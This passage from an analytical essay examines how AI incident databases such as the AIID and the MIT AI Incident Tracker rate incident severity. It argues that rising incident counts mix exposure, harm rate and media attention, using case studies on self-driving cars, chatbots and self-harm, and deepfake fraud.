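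Hoffmann and Frase do not explain why they dropped the rating. They planned to add severity and spread later as separate dimensions, and said that research into how to measure them was continuing, especially for intangible harm. Separating the two would have fixed a problem in the first edition, which mixed them. But CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024, before adding either dimension to its AIID labels. That year, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels, out of more than 750 in the database. CSET puts the number it labeled at nearly 300.

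### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Human annotators could not keep up with the database, so Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a tool that classifies incidents with a language model instead. It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which now covers 1,600 AIID incidents. Mylius (2025) explains how it works in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a post on the AIID's blog.

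The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first reads all the reports attached to an incident, summarises the incident and lists the harms in each category. In a separate request, it rates the severity of those harms from the list alone. Mylius withheld the original articles at this stage because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool saves a short justification for each decision and rates its confidence in the analysis.

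The original scale has ten categories. Five cover material harm: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover toxic content, discrimination, breaches of rights, erosion of democratic norms and invasions of privacy. Each category has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page now lists three more categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

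Because the tool rates each category of harm separately, it doesn't need a rule for how much lost money equals a broken leg. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in different categories. However, a preset chart on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. This ranks a 4 for privacy the same as a 4 for physical harm, a comparison the scale does not support.

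According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the page counts recorded incidents, so the number can rise simply because the database takes in more of them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page describes toxic and malicious content as growing more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. But "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If deepfakes make up a growing share of the database, the share of negligible ratings for toxic content will fall even if the typical deepfake is no worse. The same page reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level. That count is a poor measure of AI's total effect on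 the environment, because the scale rates individual incidents and misses diffuse harms that build up across many events.

There is still little evidence that the ratings are accurate. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, on a scale where two points is half the length.

A more formal test followed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents in ten categories, giving 100 pairs of ratings. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31, conventionally described as "fair". They then discussed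 their differences and settled on consensus ratings, which the team used to test eight language models. Several models' agreement with the consensus was 0.31 or higher without any change to their instructions.

According to the tracker's site, the tool agrees with expert consensus about as much as two independent experts agree with each other. That is a modest standard for severity, where human agreement was low. A model can meet it and still often disagree with the consensus, which came from only two people. The low human agreement also supports what Paeth and colleagues found about annotators, although ten incidents are too few to show how much people would disagree across the whole database.

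Some models also changed their answers between runs. Across three runs on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average across all the taxonomies tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. The team plans a larger study with more human-reviewed incidents and intends to reclassify the whole database with an updated model. It will set aside some human-reviewed incidents as a check, because it had refined part of its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test.

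## What a rising number of incidents shows

In January 2026, TIME magazine reported that incidents in the AIID had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that closer media scrutiny of AI explained part of the rise.

Our World in Data, a website of charts on global problems, plots the same totals from 2012 to 2024 in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). It cautions that the true number is probably higher, because the AIID relies on public media reports, and that the figures for past years keep changing.

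A headline can omit such cautions. On February 2, 2026, Atherton wrote in a round-up on the AI Incident Database's blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and point out that the "study" was an informal blog post. They see the episode as showing how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully those judgements need to be made.

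### Three reasons for a rise

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harm passes the six filters described earlier and ends up in the database. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that each harm produces one record.

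The table starts with an imaginary chatbot that produces ten records a year, and shows four ways to reach fifteen.

| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 | Recording probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| More use | 15 million | 1 | 1% | 15 |
| More dangerous chatbot | 10 million | 1.5 | 1% | 15 |
| More press attention | 10 million | 1 | 1.5% | 15 |
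| Safer chatbot, far more use | 30 million | 0.5 | 1% | 15 |

Records rise by 50% in every case, but the chatbot becomes more dangerous in only one. In the last row, it is twice as safe as before.

Self-driving cars seem to roughly fit the pattern in the last row. American law requires their operators to report certain crashes to a federal regulator, so press attention should have little effect on the count. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because they extrapolated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). Using either share alone would still give a lower crash rate than in 2024, between roughly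 4.4 and 7.5 per million miles.

Dividing AIID records by exposure is less informative, because the result is the harm rate multiplied by the probability that a harm is recorded. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with usage from 2023 to 2025. AIID incidents involving generative AI roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. On a broader index, which added lawsuits and AI companies' own enforcement figures to the incidents and user numbers to the usage measure, incidents per unit of use fell by over 80%. They conclude that the technology is becoming more reliable. That may be true, but the ratio would also fall if journalists had lost interest in the kinds of chatbot errors that made news in 2023.

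### Past totals also change

A yearly total keeps growing after the year ends because some incidents reach the database late. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The latest year on a chart is therefore incomplete, more so for some harms than others. TIME's comparison of ten months of 2025 with all of 2024 probably understated the growth in records.

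Merging duplicate records lowers past totals. Merging two names for the same company can change that company's total, even if no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers to note the date they downloaded the data.

The trend can also depend on which date is used. Abraham and colleagues first found a decline in self-driving incidents when they counted by the date of the reports, but when they counted by the date the incidents occurred, one of their models showed a rise of about 44% every 37 months.

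### The California test

California law requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's series on autonomous vehicles, which contains 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison starts in January 2019.

The AIID recorded at most 4 incidents in a month, and California recorded at most 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news takes time to appear, the team also shifted one series by up to six months. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a two-month shift, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

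The team then used a fixed rule to sort each month into one of six phases of risk, modelled on the phases of an epidemic, such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The rule depends on how high the month's figure is and whether the figures are rising. When the team applied it separately to the two series, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, on the same scale as the kappa for the severity ratings, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely better than chance.

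The two sources can diverge, as they did after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California, which had run at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the AIID rose over the next six months, though the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in media coverage.

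Abraham and colleagues conclude that the AIID's figures alone cannot show which phase of risk self-driving cars are in. They are probably right, but their comparison with California's reports does not show that media bias is the reason, because the two sets of data measure different things. California's reports cover autonomous test vehicles in one state. The AIID series covers several jurisdictions and includes Tesla cases, such as allegations in May 2021 that the company had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues excluded Tesla, whose cars need a human supervisor, only in a later analysis. A fairer test would compare California's reports with AIID incidents involving the same kind of vehicle in the same state.

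Even that test might find a weak correlation, because the AIID's monthly numbers are so small. Suppose that California averages 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the AIID has a 5% chance of recording each one, regardless of how newsworthy it is. The database would then have no media bias, but the correlation between its monthly count and the true count would be only about 0.34.

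The comparison of phases has a similar weakness. The AIID recorded no incidents in 46 of the months, and the rule labels every such month "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions every month, so it never received that label. The two series therefore had to differ in those 46 months and could have agreed in at most half of all the months.

Either the paper's dates or its number of months is also wrong. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, but the paper reports 85 and bases its percentages on that number. Correcting the error could change the exact figures but is unlikely to produce a strong correlation.

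Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by the miles driven autonomously in California from December 2020 to November 2024. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat while the rate fell, which they take as a sign that incident numbers reflect more driving rather than more danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), since a trend at least this strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

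The test does show that someone with only the AIID's monthly totals could not have worked out what was happening to collisions in California.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the number of matching AIID records rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. No official count exists to check this rise against, so the team used other sources to estimate exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicide or self-harm. They also estimated how many of those conversations went badly, working in four steps overall.

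1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. The figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. OpenAI had published this figure for ChatGPT users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
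3. They estimated the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of successive models on difficult conversations about self-harm. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, month by month, and added up each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 |
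| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On these estimates, chatbots harmed more people but became safer per conversation. Records grew 6-fold and harmful conversations 1.7-fold, so by the same formula a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to produce a record in 2025 as in 2024. Part of that increase comes from records of safety tests and composite stories. If only the six records about individual people are counted, the figure is 1.8. Both figures are rough because they start from two records in 2024, but they suggest that much of the sixfold rise came from harmful conversations being more likely to be recorded.

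The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on the third step, the share of bad replies. The rate stays the same if the estimates of user numbers or the 0.15% are too high by the same proportion throughout, because exposure and harm shrink together. The shares of bad replies come from one company's tests of its own models, but Mengesha and colleagues applied them to every chatbot. If ChatGPT's rivals had a third of the conversations and did not improve, the 2025 rate would be about 0.42, still lower than in 2024. A more serious problem is that models can behave worse in long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages. If the improvement in tests did not carry over to such conversations, the harm rate for the people most at risk may not have fallen.

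Mengesha and colleagues express only modest confidence in their result. They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while the harm rate falls, and give this classification a weight of 58.6%. "Unclassifiable" gets 31.6%, and "escalating", in which the harm rate rises, gets 9.8%. To calculate these weights, they assumed the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, margins they chose by judgement. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm figures came from the exposure figures.

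### When counts are still useful

A biased count can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. If the database records 1% of harms in each of two years, twice as many records means twice as many harms. Mengesha and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers.

The argument fails when media attention changes, as it has for AI. Abraham and colleagues tried to measure the effect of attention on recorded deepfake incidents, using Google searches for the word as a proxy. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the number of recorded incidents was 88% higher, after allowing for time and the availability of deepfake software. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and the cause could run the other way, because a notorious deepfake makes people search for the word. Using searches to correct for attention could therefore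 remove some of the real increase in harm.

Bias can also change when the mix of harms changes. Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use, mainly scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. As with the earlier decline in robot reports, the AIID's figures cannot show whether discrimination became rarer or reporters turned to other subjects.

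Records also set a lower bound on harm, provided that they are accurate and describe separate events. This bound can show that a harm exists, but it is little help in judging the trend. The chatbot records establish at least 2 harms in 2024 and at least 12 in 2025, but the true number could still have fallen, for example from three million to two million. The bound can also be far below the true number. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, several times the number of incidents in the whole database.

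Other sources provide better evidence than the AIID for the deepfake headline's claim about scale. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 AIID records of deepfake investment scams against Americans in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $632 million. "Industrial scale" fairly describes that. But nobody knows how many people the scammers approached, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether the risk to each person was rising.

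Experts can also learn from the reports behind the numbers. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's self-driving records without using California's data and picked out three turning points in the state: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Reading the reports is a better use of the database than counting them, because it shows experts what changed. But the team already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel repeated the exercise. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow mileage. This presupposes an answer to whether the harm rate is rising.

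Expert judgement can also lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Abraham and colleagues' six-phase rule classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated" for deepfakes, but they chose "endemic and unmitigated", arguing that no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. A regulator would respond very differently to the two labels.

### The Collaborative's own position

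McGregor, the database's founder, co-wrote both the California study and the chatbot study, so they are also the Collaborative's reply to critics of its totals. In them, he accepts that raw counts mix exposure, the rate of harm and how fully incidents are recorded, and he proposes ways to separate the three. Abraham and colleagues go further and warn that, without much more context, incident reports will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

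Atherton and McGregor give similar advice in the editorial guide, telling researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. The same applies to comparisons between companies. A company may have many incidents because it sells many products, or because editors used its name as a tag too freely in the past. Another reason, Atherton told Booth, is that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reports name Meta but seldom the tool that made the fake. The developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

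The Collaborative does not have the data needed to follow this advice. For widespread or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and usage data from the companies. Their chatbot estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning. As of May 2026, Google had released no such figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.
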